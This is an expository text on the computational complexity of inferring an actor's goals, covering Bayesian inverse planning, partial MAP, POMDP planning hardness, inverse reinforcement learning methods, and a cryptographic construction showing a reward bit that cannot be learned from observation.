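An action has probability 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The initial state is true, and each later state is true only if the previous state was true and the condition for that step's action held. The onlooker observes that every action and every state is true.

Each of the nine goal variables is equally likely to be yes or no, so each of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations has a prior probability of 1/512. The combination that encodes guests 1, 2 and 4 passes the first three checks, but guests 1 and 4 have never met, so the fourth action has probability 0 and so does the whole combination. For guests 2, 4 and 5, every action has probability 1, and multiplying these by the prior gives 1/512. No other combination passes all five checks, so the combination for guests 2, 4 and 5 has a posterior probability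 of 1. If guests 2 and 5 had never met, all 512 combinations would have probability 0, and the correct output would be that no explanation exists.

The same construction works for any number of people and any size of group. A goal assignment with non-zero probability exists exactly when the clique exists, so goal inference is NP-hard. The network stays small because each action involves at most two guests. For ten guests out of a hundred neighbours, it has 70 goal variables and 54 actions. The action tables have fewer than two million rows in total, but the goal variables have more than 10²¹ combinations. A clever search can skip most of these combinations, but unless P = NP, no method runs in polynomial time on every such network.

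Even when all the probabilities in the action tables are 0 or 1, it is hard to determine whether any combination of goals is possible, so the hardness does not come from choosing between explanations that are almost equally good. The proof applies to both an ordinary onlooker and someone receiving a message, because the problem is to find the values of all the goals.

The definition allows any numbers in the tables, including numbers that no sensible actor's plans would produce. But restricting the model to sensible actors is unlikely to make inference easy, because the host's behaviour has an obvious purpose and still produces the tables for Clique. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often goals depend on each other this strongly in everyday behaviour.

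### Goals the observer does not ask about

Observers often care about only some of an actor's goals. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish communicative goals, which the actor wants the observer to recognise, from instrumental goals, which are all the actor's other goals. They give the example of a driver who signals to another driver at night that his lights are off, while also trying to drive safely and stay on route. The other driver needs to understand the signal but doesn't need to know the route.

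The observer can't simply leave the other goals out, because they affect how probable the actions are. Suppose that an oncoming driver flashes her headlights at you, and four combinations of goals are possible:

| Is she telling you that your lights are off? | What else is she trying to do? | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | Read a road sign | 0.4 |
| Yes | Get to the harbour | 0.2 |
| Yes | Get to the station | 0.2 |
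| Yes | Get home | 0.2 |

The most probable single combination of goals is that she is trying to read a sign and isn't telling you anything. But the probability that she is telling you about your lights is 0.6, because she could be doing that while going to any of three places. To find out whether she is telling you about your lights, you have to add up the probabilities over every combination of her other goals. With 30 other yes/no goals, the sum for each possible answer has over a billion terms.

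Inferring all of an actor's goals is a most probable explanation (MPE) problem, in which every variable is either something the observer has seen or something the observer wants to infer. Inferring only the communicative goals is a partial MAP (maximum a posteriori) problem whenever the actor may also have instrumental goals, because those are neither seen nor being inferred. The solution to a partial MAP problem is the set of values for the variables being inferred that has the highest total probability, summed over all values of the remaining unseen variables.

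Partial MAP is the harder of the two. Park and Darwiche (2004), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, proved that it is NP^PP-complete. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of a very large set of possibilities meet some condition, and evaluating a long sum of probabilities is a problem of this kind. NP^PP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer could check in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to PP questions. In partial MAP, a proposed solution is a set of values for the variables being asked about, and checking it means evaluating such a sum.

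NP^PP lies within PSPACE and contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. For MPE, deciding whether some combination, together with the observations, reaches a given probability is only NP-complete. Park and Darwiche's result applies to Bayesian networks in general. For networks with the structure used in inverse planning, van Rooij and colleagues prove NP-hardness, a weaker result.

If a network's arrows form a tree, an observer can solve MPE in polynomial time by working inwards from the leaves. De Campos's *New Complexity Results for MAP in Bayesian Networks* shows that partial MAP stays hard even on trees, including "naive Bayes" networks, in which a single cause has many separate effects.

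An observer might save time by ignoring goals that make no difference. For example, whether the driver is going to the harbour or the station may not change what the flash means. In *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout bases a heuristic on the observation that many of the variables an observer neither sees nor asks about are irrelevant in this way. However, computing how relevant a variable is can itself be NP-hard, and a later paper, *Solving MAP with domain knowledge*, investigates on benchmark networks whether the computation is worth the time it takes.

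### Which quantities have to be small

Van Rooij and colleagues also examined when inference is fixed-parameter tractable for the receiver of a message. The parameters they considered include the numbers of instrumental goals, communicative goals and observed actions, and the ambiguity of the signal, which they measure as 1 − p, where p is the probability of the best explanation.

Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, report the corresponding results from the 2013 paper. The 2013 analysis doesn't separate communicative from instrumental goals, but it also considers the number of values that each goal or action variable can take. In the table, "intractable" means that no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm exists, assuming a counterpart of P ≠ NP that most theorists accept.

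| Model | Quantities that are small | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver (2011) | None | NP-hard |
| Receiver (2011) | Instrumental goals, actions | Intractable |
| Receiver (2011) | Communicative goals, ambiguity, actions | Intractable |
| Receiver (2011) | Instrumental goals, communicative goals | Tractable |
| Receiver (2011) | Instrumental goals, ambiguity | Tractable |
| Goal inference (2013) | Goals, actions, values per action | Intractable |
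| Goal inference (2013) | Values per goal, actions, values per action | Intractable |
| Goal inference (2013) | Goals, values per goal | Tractable |
| Goal inference (2013) | Ambiguity, values per goal | Tractable |

The receiver's problem stays intractable even when there are few communicative goals and ambiguity is low, so neither condition is enough on its own. Van Rooij and colleagues prove this by modifying the Clique construction. The goals that encode the group become instrumental goals, which the receiver doesn't have to infer, and the receiver infers only a new yes/no goal. The probability tables make the answer almost certainly yes if the clique exists and certainly no if it doesn't. Ambiguity is therefore low in both cases, but finding the right answer still requires solving Clique.

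When there are few instrumental and communicative goals, the receiver can try every combination. Five yes/no goals of each kind give 1,024 combinations, and scoring each one takes little work because the receiver has seen all the actions and states. A longer sequence of actions only adds more terms to multiply.

The tractable cases that rely on low ambiguity depend on how one measures p, and they probably aren't tractable if p is the posterior. Van Rooij and colleagues describe p as the probability of the most probable attribution of communicative goals, which seems to mean the posterior. In the dinner party example, there are no instrumental goals and the guest list that fits has a posterior of 1. If a high posterior made inference easy, an observer could quickly find the only clique of a given size in any large town. Valiant and Vazirani proved in the 1980s that a fast method for problems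 with exactly one solution would lead to fast randomised algorithms for everything in NP, which few theorists believe exist.

The tractability result does hold if p is the joint probability of the goals and the observations, which is only 1/512 at the dinner party. A combination's joint probability can't be higher than its prior, and at most 1/p combinations can have a prior of p or more. The observer can build combinations one goal at a time and drop any whose prior falls below p. If p is 0.1, at most ten combinations remain. Inference is easy in this case because the observer already considered these goals fairly likely. A signal with only one possible meaning can still take exponential time to interpret if that meaning was one of a vast number of equally likely ones beforehand.

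The number of values per goal matters because the same goals can be written in different ways. The dinner party could have three goal variables, one per guest, with six values each, instead of nine yes/no variables. In a town of n people, there would still be three goals and five actions, but n³ combinations. For a group of k guests there are nᵏ combinations, and Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable for k. This is why inference stays intractable when goals and actions are few but each goal can have many values. The yes/no version limits every goal to two values but needs more goals as the town grows, with three guests requiring 30 yes/no variables in a town of 1,000 people.

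The receiver result for few goals therefore assumes that the number of values per goal is also limited. Van Rooij and colleagues' algorithm takes time that grows with vᵏ, where v is the largest number of values any goal can have and k is the total number of goals. With 1,000 values per goal, one goal gives 1,000 possibilities, two give a million, and five give 10¹⁵. So a computer can easily handle one or two such goals, even though the table lists the case of few goals with many values as intractable. The search becomes impractical when an actor pursues several such goals at once.

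### Why people manage anyway

People usually recognise each other's goals quickly, and researchers disagree about what this implies for Bayesian inverse planning. Gigerenzer, a psychologist known for his work on simple rules of thumb, argued in 2008 that a model of cognition must be tractable in the real world, and concluded that this "eliminates NP-hard models" (quoted by Zeppi and Blokpoel). On this view, people must infer goals in some other way.

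Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the model is too general and should be restricted. It specifies an answer for every possible network, including networks that no brain or computer could process quickly. If people infer goals quickly only in certain kinds of situation, a model limited to those situations could be both accurate and tractable. The researchers reject the idea that people only approximate the Bayesian answer, because Kwisthout and others have found that approximation is also intractable in general (Kwisthout's paper on this is *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*).

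Their position also differs from two older views of communication. Some neuroscientists have proposed that the brain extracts intentions directly from observed movements, without much inference. But the same movement can have different meanings. A raised thumb, for example, can mean "OK", "move up" or "let him live". Levinson, who studies language, argued instead that communication is intractable in principle, because any signal could have an indefinite number of intentions behind it. The NP-hardness proof shows that inference can be intractable even when the observer has a finite and complete set of possible goals and knows exactly how each affects behaviour.

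Van Rooij and colleagues suggest testing their proposal with games in which players must communicate without shared conventions. The experimenter could vary how many instrumental goals a player pursues while communicating. They predict that communication will be efficient while the three critical quantities (instrumental goals, communicative goals and ambiguity) are small. Once two of them become large, players should slow down, make more mistakes or show more brain activity. According to their table of results, though, a large number of instrumental goals alone should be enough to cause this.

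The test is not fully decisive. The theory describes how computation grows but not at what number of goals a person would start to struggle. If the predictions fail, the model may be wrong, but van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead be exploiting a quantity that nobody has analysed yet. The shape of the network is one possibility. At the dinner party, every guest shares an action with every other guest. If each goal shared actions only with its neighbours in a chain, an observer inferring all the goals could find the best combination in polynomial time, however many goals there were.

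An actor who wants to be understood can also help by setting other goals aside for a moment and choosing a clear signal. But van Rooij and colleagues prove that choosing the signal is intractable even when the actor has few goals of either kind. It becomes tractable if the sequence of actions is also short, because the actor can then work out how the receiver would interpret every possible sequence. With two options at each step, there are 1,024 sequences to test for ten steps and about a trillion for forty.

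A broader explanation, the philosopher Zawidzki's mindshaping hypothesis, is that people can understand each other quickly because societies make their members alike. Teachers pass on standard ways of doing things, communities enforce norms, and children copy adults, often down to details that serve no purpose. On this view, the resulting uniformity makes goals easier to infer without changing how observers infer them.

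Zeppi and Blokpoel find that this proposal meets only some of the conditions required by the tractability results. Habits and cultural codes may limit the number of goals people pursue at once. Teaching and norms may make the connection between actions and goals less ambiguous, and a culture may also limit the available actions. Rituals may shorten the sequences of actions observers must interpret, although most behaviour isn't ritual. But both tractable cases in the 2013 model also require each goal variable to have few values, and Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no mindshaping mechanism that would ensure this. Sharing goals with one's neighbours isn't enough, because the set of shared goals could still be enormous.

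They conclude that a limit on the number of values per goal is necessary for tractability, but the results they cite don't establish this. Without such a limit, having few goals is not enough, even if there are also few actions. But they note that no one has shown whether low ambiguity alone would be enough, and they consider it prudent to assume that it would not. Their conclusion also depends on how one divides up goals, since a single goal with 1,024 values carries the same information as ten yes/no goals. An observer who tries every combination needs the total number of combinations to be manageable. If culture gets people to pursue only one or two goals at a time, that total may be manageable even with a thousand options for each goal.

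This leaves open where the options come from. Zeppi and Blokpoel suggest that some cognitive process may select the relevant intentions, perhaps with help from mindshaping, but note that deciding what is relevant is a notoriously hard problem. Van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the observer already knows which goals and actions matter, and that working this out could take a great deal of computation. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) examines how people come up with plausible goals. Someone who sees a neighbour leave home with a shopping bag and wonders which of two shops she is going to has already ruled out nearly all her other possible goals, and the NP-hardness proof does not include the computation needed to do that.

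## When the actor or the observer cannot see everything

A walker may not know whether the café ahead is open, and an onlooker may lose sight of the walker behind a parked van. The walker's uncertainty makes inference much harder than the onlooker's does, because it changes the planning problem. If the walker sees everything and the description lists every state, inference over a list of goals takes polynomial time, even when the onlooker misses part of the walk. If the walker cannot see everything, planning is PSPACE-complete even when the description lists every state, and it becomes undecidable if nothing limits the number of steps.

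### Gaps in the observer's record

Suppose the actor starts in the middle of the seven-square corridor, and the observer next sees them three steps later, one square to the right. The actor must have stepped right twice and left once, in one of three orders. Under goal B, each order has probability 0.881 × 0.881 × 0.119, for a total of 0.277. Under goal A, the total is 0.038. With equal priors, P(B) is 0.88, the same as after one visible step to the right, because the step left cancels one of the steps right.

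Listing the orders works only for short gaps, since 50 hidden steps allow 2⁵⁰ sequences. The observer can instead keep one number per square, F(s), the total probability of all the hidden paths that end there. F starts at 1 on the square where the observer last saw the actor and 0 elsewhere. Each hidden step updates it:

new F(s′) = the sum, over all states s and actions a, of F(s) × P(a | s, goal) × P(s′ | s, a)

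When the actor comes back into view, the observer sets F to zero on every square that contradicts the sighting. At the end of the record, the sum of F over all squares is the likelihood of everything the observer saw. This shortcut is a form of dynamic programming. It works because an actor who sees the whole state chooses the next step without regard to how they got there, so paths that reach the same square can be merged.

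In the corridor, each hidden step takes at most 14 products (seven squares and two directions), so 50 hidden steps take at most 700 per goal. With S states and A actions, one hidden step takes on the order of A × S² operations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the same count for one sweep of a standard planning method. Filling in a hidden step therefore takes about as much computation as one sweep of the planning that the observer has to do anyway. The same sum applies when the observer sees the states but not the actions, or hears footsteps without seeing where they lead. Kitani and colleagues (2012) and Bogert and Doshi (2014) used models of this kind for IRL from partly visible demonstrations.

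The method needs a number for every state, so it doesn't help when the problem is described compactly. Gaps in the observations also complicate inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where the observer searches over reward functions instead of a short list of goals. Different rewards can make different hidden paths likely, so the likelihood may have several peaks, and a method that climbs to the nearest peak can miss the highest one.

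The observer may never see some of the actor's reasons. Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices often assume that the actor always takes the best action but knows something the observer doesn't, such as a passing whim that makes one option slightly more attractive today. Rawat and Rust explain that such an actor looks partly random to the observer despite never making a mistake. Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the formula for one case. If every action gets a fresh random bonus at every step, drawn from an extreme-value distribution, the observer should expect each action with probability exp(Q) ÷ the sum of exp(Q), where Q includes the bonuses the actor expects later. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 1, so the observer can average over every possible whim with almost no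 extra computation. The formula requires the bonuses to be independent from one step to the next. The observer would have to treat a whim that lasted all day as another candidate goal.

### Acting on a belief

In a POMDP the actor doesn't see the state and only receives signals that depend on it. The actor's belief state b gives each state s a probability b(s). After taking action a and receiving signal z, the actor forms a new belief by Bayes' rule:

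b′(s′) = O(z | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all states s′

Here O(z | s′) is the probability of signal z in state s′. The sum over s gives the predicted probability that the action led to s′, and multiplying by O(z | s′) corrects this prediction using the signal.

Suppose a walker thinks a café is as likely to be open as closed, then notices that its window is dark. An open café has a dark window with probability 0.2, and a closed one with probability 0.9. Walking past doesn't open or close the café, so the prediction stays at 0.5 for each state. Multiplying each prediction by the probability of a dark window gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for open and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for closed. These sum to 0.55, so the walker now believes the café is open with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.18.

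The belief contains everything from the past that bears on the actor's future choices, so one can treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs and, in principle, plan in it by the usual methods. But there are far more beliefs than states. Suppose an actor on the 153-square grid isn't sure which square they are on, and their probabilities are all multiples of a tenth. About 2.6 × 10¹⁵ beliefs are possible, compared with 153 states. In reality, probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs, although an actor with a known starting belief can reach only finitely many of them in a limited number of steps.

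A plan can also be too long to write down. In an MDP, a policy needs one entry per state, or one per state and time step if there is a deadline, but in a POMDP the best action may depend on every signal so far. With two possible signals at each step, a table with an entry for every sequence of up to 30 signals has over 2.1 billion entries.

### How hard the forward problem becomes

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning in a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is PSPACE-complete when the input describes the process explicitly and the number of steps is at most polynomial in the input's size. Planning from compact descriptions is in the same class, but planning in a POMDP is this hard even if there are few states and the input lists all of them.

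Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show where the difficulty comes from with a construction that starts from a game on a logical formula with true/false variables. The actor's choices and coin flips alternately set the variables, and the actor wins if the formula comes out true. Deciding whether the actor has a strategy that wins more than half the time is PSPACE-complete.

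Turning the game into an explicit POMDP requires a world with few states, too few to store the values of all n variables, which have 2ⁿ combinations. The actor therefore has to remember the values, and could lie when it later has to report them as the formula is checked. To discourage this, the state includes a hidden record of one variable, picked at random, and an actor whose answer contradicts the record gets no further reward. Any lie is risky because the actor doesn't know which variable is recorded, and the game is repeated enough times that lying is not worthwhile. If the actor could see the whole state, it would know which variable was recorded and could safely lie about all the others.

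The difficulty depends on how much of the past the actor's policy may use. Lusena and colleagues collect and extend the results for a finite number of steps:

| What the actor's choice may depend on | Deciding whether some policy earns more than zero | A fast method that always gets within a fixed fraction of the best exists only if |
|---|---|---|
| The current signal | NP-complete | P = NP |
| The current signal and the time | NP-complete | P = NP |
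| All the signals so far | PSPACE-complete | P = PSPACE |

The middle column allows negative rewards. In the right-hand column, rewards are never negative, and the "fixed fraction" can be very small. No polynomial-time method can guarantee even 1% of the best possible reward unless the classes coincide. For an actor who uses all the signals, this applies only to computing the value of the best policy, since the policy itself may be too long to write out.

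The proof for an actor who receives no useful signals turns a small difference in the chance of success into a large one. It starts with a formula of m clauses, each a simple condition on a few yes/no variables. One clause is chosen at random, and the actor must set all the variables to satisfy it without knowing which clause it is. If some setting satisfies every clause, the actor can always pass. Otherwise every setting breaks at least one clause, and the actor fails with probability at least 1/m. Lusena and colleagues put m² copies of this test in a row and give a reward only for passing them all. With 20 clauses, the actor's best chance of passing all 400 tests is either 1 or less than about two in a billion. A method that guaranteed even 1% of the best reward could distinguish these two cases and so solve an NP-hard problem.

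These are worst-case results, and Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and nearly optimal on many POMDPs. They note that one bit of memory is enough for the best policy in a well-known test maze. They also cite Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko, who showed that a fast method can get close to the best value when the aim is to reach a goal and only a fixed number of states can produce the same signal. Planning also falls into a lower complexity class when the policy must have a short description. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places that version in NP^PP, which also contains partial MAP.

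Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every input. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) showed this in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, using a known result about simple machines that read a string of letters and change state at random after each one. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with probability above a given threshold. Finding such a string is a planning problem in which each letter is an action and the actor observes nothing.

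Their result covers total, average and discounted rewards, but it matters less in practice for discounted ones. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, show that approximation is also undecidable, but only for undiscounted objectives. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 149 adds less than 0.01 to the total. A planner can ignore those later steps and solve a finite problem, although that may still take exponential time. No program can always decide whether the exact value exceeds a given number, though, since the value may lie arbitrarily close to it.

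### Disliking the café, or thinking it closed

When an actor has beliefs, an observer has to explain its behaviour by its goals and beliefs together. Suppose a walker is looking for coffee. The near café is one step away across the road, and the far café is three steps further along. The walker has to go to the near café's door to find out whether it is open, and if it is closed, has to cross back before walking on. The far café is certainly open, and everyone finds it acceptable. The observer sees the walker pass the near café and go on towards the far one.

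There are two possible preferences (the near café is acceptable or it isn't) and, to begin with, two possible beliefs (it is open or it is closed). This gives four hypotheses:

| Near café acceptable to the walker? | Walker's belief | Expected cost of crossing | Cost of walking on | P(walks on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Open | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Yes | Closed | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
| No | Open | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |
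| No | Closed | 5 | 3 | 0.88 |

The probabilities come from the Boltzmann-rational rule with β = 1, as in the corridor. Walking on counts against only the first hypothesis, and the other three explain it equally well. What the observer concludes about the walker's taste therefore depends on what the observer assumes about the walker's belief. If the observer initially thinks the two preferences equally likely and independent of the belief, the results are:

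| Observer's prior that the walker believes the near café is closed | Posterior that the walker dislikes it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

In the last row, walking past the café tells the observer nothing about the walker's taste.

Knowing what the walker could see helps the observer work out what the walker believes. Suppose the walker initially thinks the near café is as likely to be open as closed, and can see its window before deciding whether to cross. If the window is dark, the walker's belief that the café is open falls to 0.18, and crossing has an expected cost of about 4.3. A walker who likes the café would then walk on with probability 0.78, so the posterior for dislike after seeing the walker walk on is only 0.53. If the window is lit, the walker's belief rises to 0.89, and walking on raises the posterior for dislike to 0.84.

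The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of cafés. With ten cafés, each acceptable or not and each believed open or closed, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, hypotheses. If the walker can instead assign each café one of 11 probabilities of being open, from 0 to 1 in tenths, there are about 27 trillion. An observer who knows the walker's starting belief and sees every signal the walker receives can compute the walker's belief from the update formula. That leaves only the 1,024 combinations of preferences, although the observer still has to solve a POMDP for each one.

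An observer who doesn't see the signals must consider every sequence that the walker might have received, and the method for filling in hidden steps works less well. In the corridor, the observer could merge all hidden paths to the same square. Here, two walkers on the same spot may have passed different windows, so they may hold different beliefs and later act differently. A street with 20 windows, each lit or dark, has over a million possible sequences of signals. The observer can merge paths again if the walker has a small memory with a fixed number of settings, M. The observer then keeps one number for each of the S × M combinations of state and memory setting.

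### Inferring rewards from actors with beliefs

Choi and Kim (2011) extended Ng and Russell's approach to POMDPs, where the test for optimality has to hold at every belief rather than in every state, as in an MDP. They check it at finitely many beliefs, so a reward can pass even if the policy is not optimal at some unchecked belief. The observer must know the entire POMDP except the reward, and have either the actor's policy or a record from which to compute the actor's beliefs. When the observer has only a record, the method runs an ordinary POMDP solver for the rewards it tries. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) reports that methods of this kind had handled POMDPs with tens of states.

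*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reports an algorithm that handles tens of thousands of states. The observer has to know the transition and signal probabilities, the starting belief, the features that make up the reward, the actor's actions, and the signals the actor received. From these, the observer computes the actor's belief at each step and averages each feature over that belief. The algorithm then looks for a reward and a policy that would produce the same discounted feature totals.

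Of the many policies that can match the totals, Djeumou and colleagues choose the one with the highest causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable each action is given only what has happened up to that point. This avoids assumptions that the demonstrations don't require. In an MDP, maximising causal entropy is a convex optimisation problem, so any locally optimal solution is also the best overall. Under partial observability the problem is no longer convex, because the policy must act identically in all states that give the same signal. The algorithm therefore repeatedly solves a linear approximation around its current solution and checks whether the result is an improvement. It reaches a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best overall, so the method doesn't contradict the hardness results.

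The observer can also supply a rule that the task must obey, written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In one example, a robot must stay on the road while it drives to a target and then returns home. The algorithm accepts only policies that satisfy the rule with at least a chosen probability. In experiments, which included a simulated ground robot in a detailed three-dimensional world, policies learned with such rules outperformed those learned without them, and the difference grew as the number of demonstrations fell. These results are useful evidence for training robots but less so for inferring goals, because the rule already states part of what the actor wants, and a policy can perform well even if the recovered reward isn't the actor's own.

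Chang and colleagues drop the assumption that the observer knows how the world works. Their method, structural estimation, infers both the reward and the hidden dynamics. The logarithm of the likelihood splits into two parts. The first measures how well the assumed dynamics predict the signals. The second measures how well the assumed reward predicts the actions, given the beliefs that an actor with those dynamics would hold. They fit the dynamics first, then improve the reward step by step, solving a planning problem over beliefs for each reward they try. The method is guaranteed to converge to a point where small changes no longer help, but that point may be only a local maximum.

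They also prove that for the data to determine the answer, the observer has to know the number of hidden states, the actor's starting belief and discount factor, the distribution of the private bonuses, and the rewards for one reference action. The actor and the observer must also both be able to see the signals. An error in the assumed starting belief matters little if the record is long.

One test of the method used a much-studied set of records on bus engine replacement and treated each engine's true condition as hidden from the manager. The log-likelihood improved by 17.7% over an earlier analysis. Some of the gain may come from using a more flexible model, but the estimates also showed a pattern that the earlier analysis had missed. Buses whose engines the manager apparently believed to be in worse condition drove fewer miles and cost more to maintain.

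The actor in these models can't see everything but understands correctly how the world works. In the inverse rational control of Kwon and colleagues (2020), the actor may be wrong about how the world works but plans well given its assumptions, and the observer infers both those assumptions and the reward. To avoid solving a new POMDP for every guess, they train one neural network that takes a reward and a set of assumptions as input and acts well across a range of them. The observer then searches for the inputs that make the recorded behaviour most probable. Most of the planning happens once, during training, but inference is only as good as the network's approximation. The observer also has to know how the real world works and specify the range in advance, and can't discover a misconception outside that range. Errors in the actor's planning, rather than its beliefs, are a separate problem.

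### What is proved about the inverse problem

The results of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, Madani and colleagues, and Lusena and colleagues all concern planning. Djeumou and colleagues cite the difficulty of planning as an obstacle to IRL because many methods solve a planning problem for every reward they try. In the worst case, those methods are therefore at least as slow as planning. But the slowness of some methods doesn't prove that the inverse problem is hard, and Ng and Russell's observer, who is given a policy in an MDP, doesn't have to plan.

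A short reduction, not taken from these papers, shows that one version of the inverse problem is itself PSPACE-hard. The reduction starts with any planning task in an explicit POMDP with a limited number of steps, and first lets the actor choose between entering the task and taking a safe reward c and stopping. The observer sees the actor enter. An optimal actor who wants the rewards in the task would enter only if the best plan is worth at least c. To tell whether this candidate reward fits the single observed action, the observer must therefore decide whether the task's value reaches c, which is PSPACE-hard.

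The problem is no easier when the actor is noisy. In Lusena and colleagues' construction, the value of the task is high if the formula game can be won and much lower if it can't. Let c lie between these two values, and multiply all rewards by a large number. A Boltzmann-rational actor who wants the rewards then almost always enters if the game can be won and almost never enters if it can't. Suppose the only two candidates are these rewards and a reward of zero everywhere, under which the actor enters half the time. With equal priors, once the actor enters, the posterior of the first candidate is about 2/3 if the game can be won and about 0 if it can't. Estimating the posterior even roughly is therefore PSPACE-hard, even with only two candidates and one observed action.

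If the number of steps is unlimited, the same choice combined with Madani and colleagues' theorem makes it undecidable whether a given reward fits an optimal actor's first action. Both arguments apply only when the observer must judge a particular reward. An observer who may return any reward that fits can return a reward of zero everywhere, as in an MDP.

Economists have a way of testing for goals that involves no forward planning. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes its classical form, which applies to choices under a budget. Suppose an observer has recorded the prices and purchases on N shopping trips. Afriat's theorem states that some sensible utility function explains all the purchases exactly when there are numbers φ and positive numbers λ, one of each per trip, such that for every pair of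 trips s and k

φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ × (the cost of basket s at the prices of trip k − the cost of basket k at those prices).

With 100 trips, this is a linear program with 10,000 inequalities and 200 unknowns, and its solution gives a utility function that fits. Krishnamurthy also describes extensions to actors who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, including actors who gather evidence and must decide when to stop. In the stopping problems, the observer reconstructs the costs of stopping and of continuing. All these problems have much more structure than a general POMDP, so the fact that they are tractable doesn't contradict the PSPACE-hardness result above.

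Another hardness result applies to observers who, like those of Chang and colleagues, have to learn the hidden dynamics. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, point out that estimating the parameters of a POMDP is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, where a learner has to identify a secret subset of a list of bits. Each example contains random values for all the bits and a label, sometimes wrong, for whether an odd number of the secret ones are on. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Estimating the parameters is still this hard when the actor's sequence of actions is fixed in advance, so the difficulty doesn't come from planning or from the number of candidate goals. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, unlimited data from the first two periods would determine the hidden dynamics, but their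 theorem gives no bound on how long the dynamics take to compute.

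## A cryptographic case in which one bit of reward cannot be learned

The hardness results about planning don't apply if the actor's own task is easy, and worst-case results don't show how often an observer will meet a hard instance. Vanessa Kosoy's *IRL is hard*, a September 2016 post on an AI alignment forum, describes a case without either limitation. If public-key cryptography exists, a polynomial-time observer of this environment learns almost nothing about one unknown bit of the actor's reward after watching any polynomial number of episodes. The actor, the environment and the reward all need only polynomial time.

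### Public keys and parities

In public-key encryption, someone creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it without the private key would take impractically long. Kosoy uses a trapdoor permutation, which encrypts each string of n bits as a string of n bits and never encrypts two strings the same way. Each encrypted string therefore comes from exactly one message, and anyone can check a guess at the message by encrypting it.

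The construction also uses parities. The parity t·x of two n-bit strings t and x is 0 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is even, and 1 if it is odd. For example, if x is 1011 and t is 0110, both have a 1 only in the third position, so t·x = 1.

Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that a single parity of a message can be as hard to find as the whole message. Suppose someone sees a random string t and the encrypted form of a random message x. If no fast method can recover x, no fast method can predict the parity t·x noticeably better than random guessing.

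### One episode

Besides the actor and the observer, the game has two programs. The gamemaster runs the game, and the adversary tries to minimise the actor's reward. The actor and the gamemaster know the bit α on which the reward depends. The observer starts out thinking that 0 and 1 are equally likely. An episode has six steps:

1. The gamemaster creates two key pairs, posts the public keys and keeps both private keys.
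2. The adversary secretly sends the gamemaster some guesses about what the actor will do.
3. The actor picks two random messages, x₁ and x₂, encrypts each with its own public key, and posts the encrypted versions, y₁ and y₂.
4. The gamemaster decrypts both messages and tosses a coin, β. If β = 0, it picks random strings t₁ and t₂ for which both parities, t₁·x₁ and t₂·x₂, equal 1 − α. If β = 1, it picks random strings for which the two parities differ. It posts t₁ and t₂.
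5. The actor opens one of the two messages by posting its number and its text.
6. The gamemaster posts the adversary's guesses.

The actor earns one point for opening a message truthfully, which the gamemaster checks by encrypting the text again. It earns a second point if the parity of the opened message equals α. The actor wrote both messages, so it can compute both parities without a private key. Its best strategy is to open a message with parity α if there is one, and otherwise to choose at random.

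| α | β | Parities of the two messages | Parity of the opened message | Parity of the unopened message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | One 0, one 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Both 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 |

The observer can compute the parity of the opened message, but this parity shows only whether α and β are equal, and the observer doesn't know β. Whatever α is, the parity is 0 in half of all episodes and 1 in the other half.

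The parity of the unopened message is always 1 − α, so knowing it would reveal α. But the observer has only the encrypted version of the message, and by Goldreich and Levin's theorem, no fast program can use that to distinguish the original message's parity from a random bit.

Watching more episodes doesn't help, because the gamemaster creates new keys each time. Suppose a fast observer could tell 1,000 episodes with α = 0 from 1,000 episodes with α = 1. If we switched the episodes from α = 0 to α = 1 one at a time, at least one switch would account for at least a thousandth of the total change in the observer's output. A codebreaker could then insert a stranger's encrypted message at that point, generate the other 999 episodes itself, and use the observer to predict a parity of the stranger's message. This argument works only if the actor and the gamemaster are fast, since the codebreaker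 has to simulate both.

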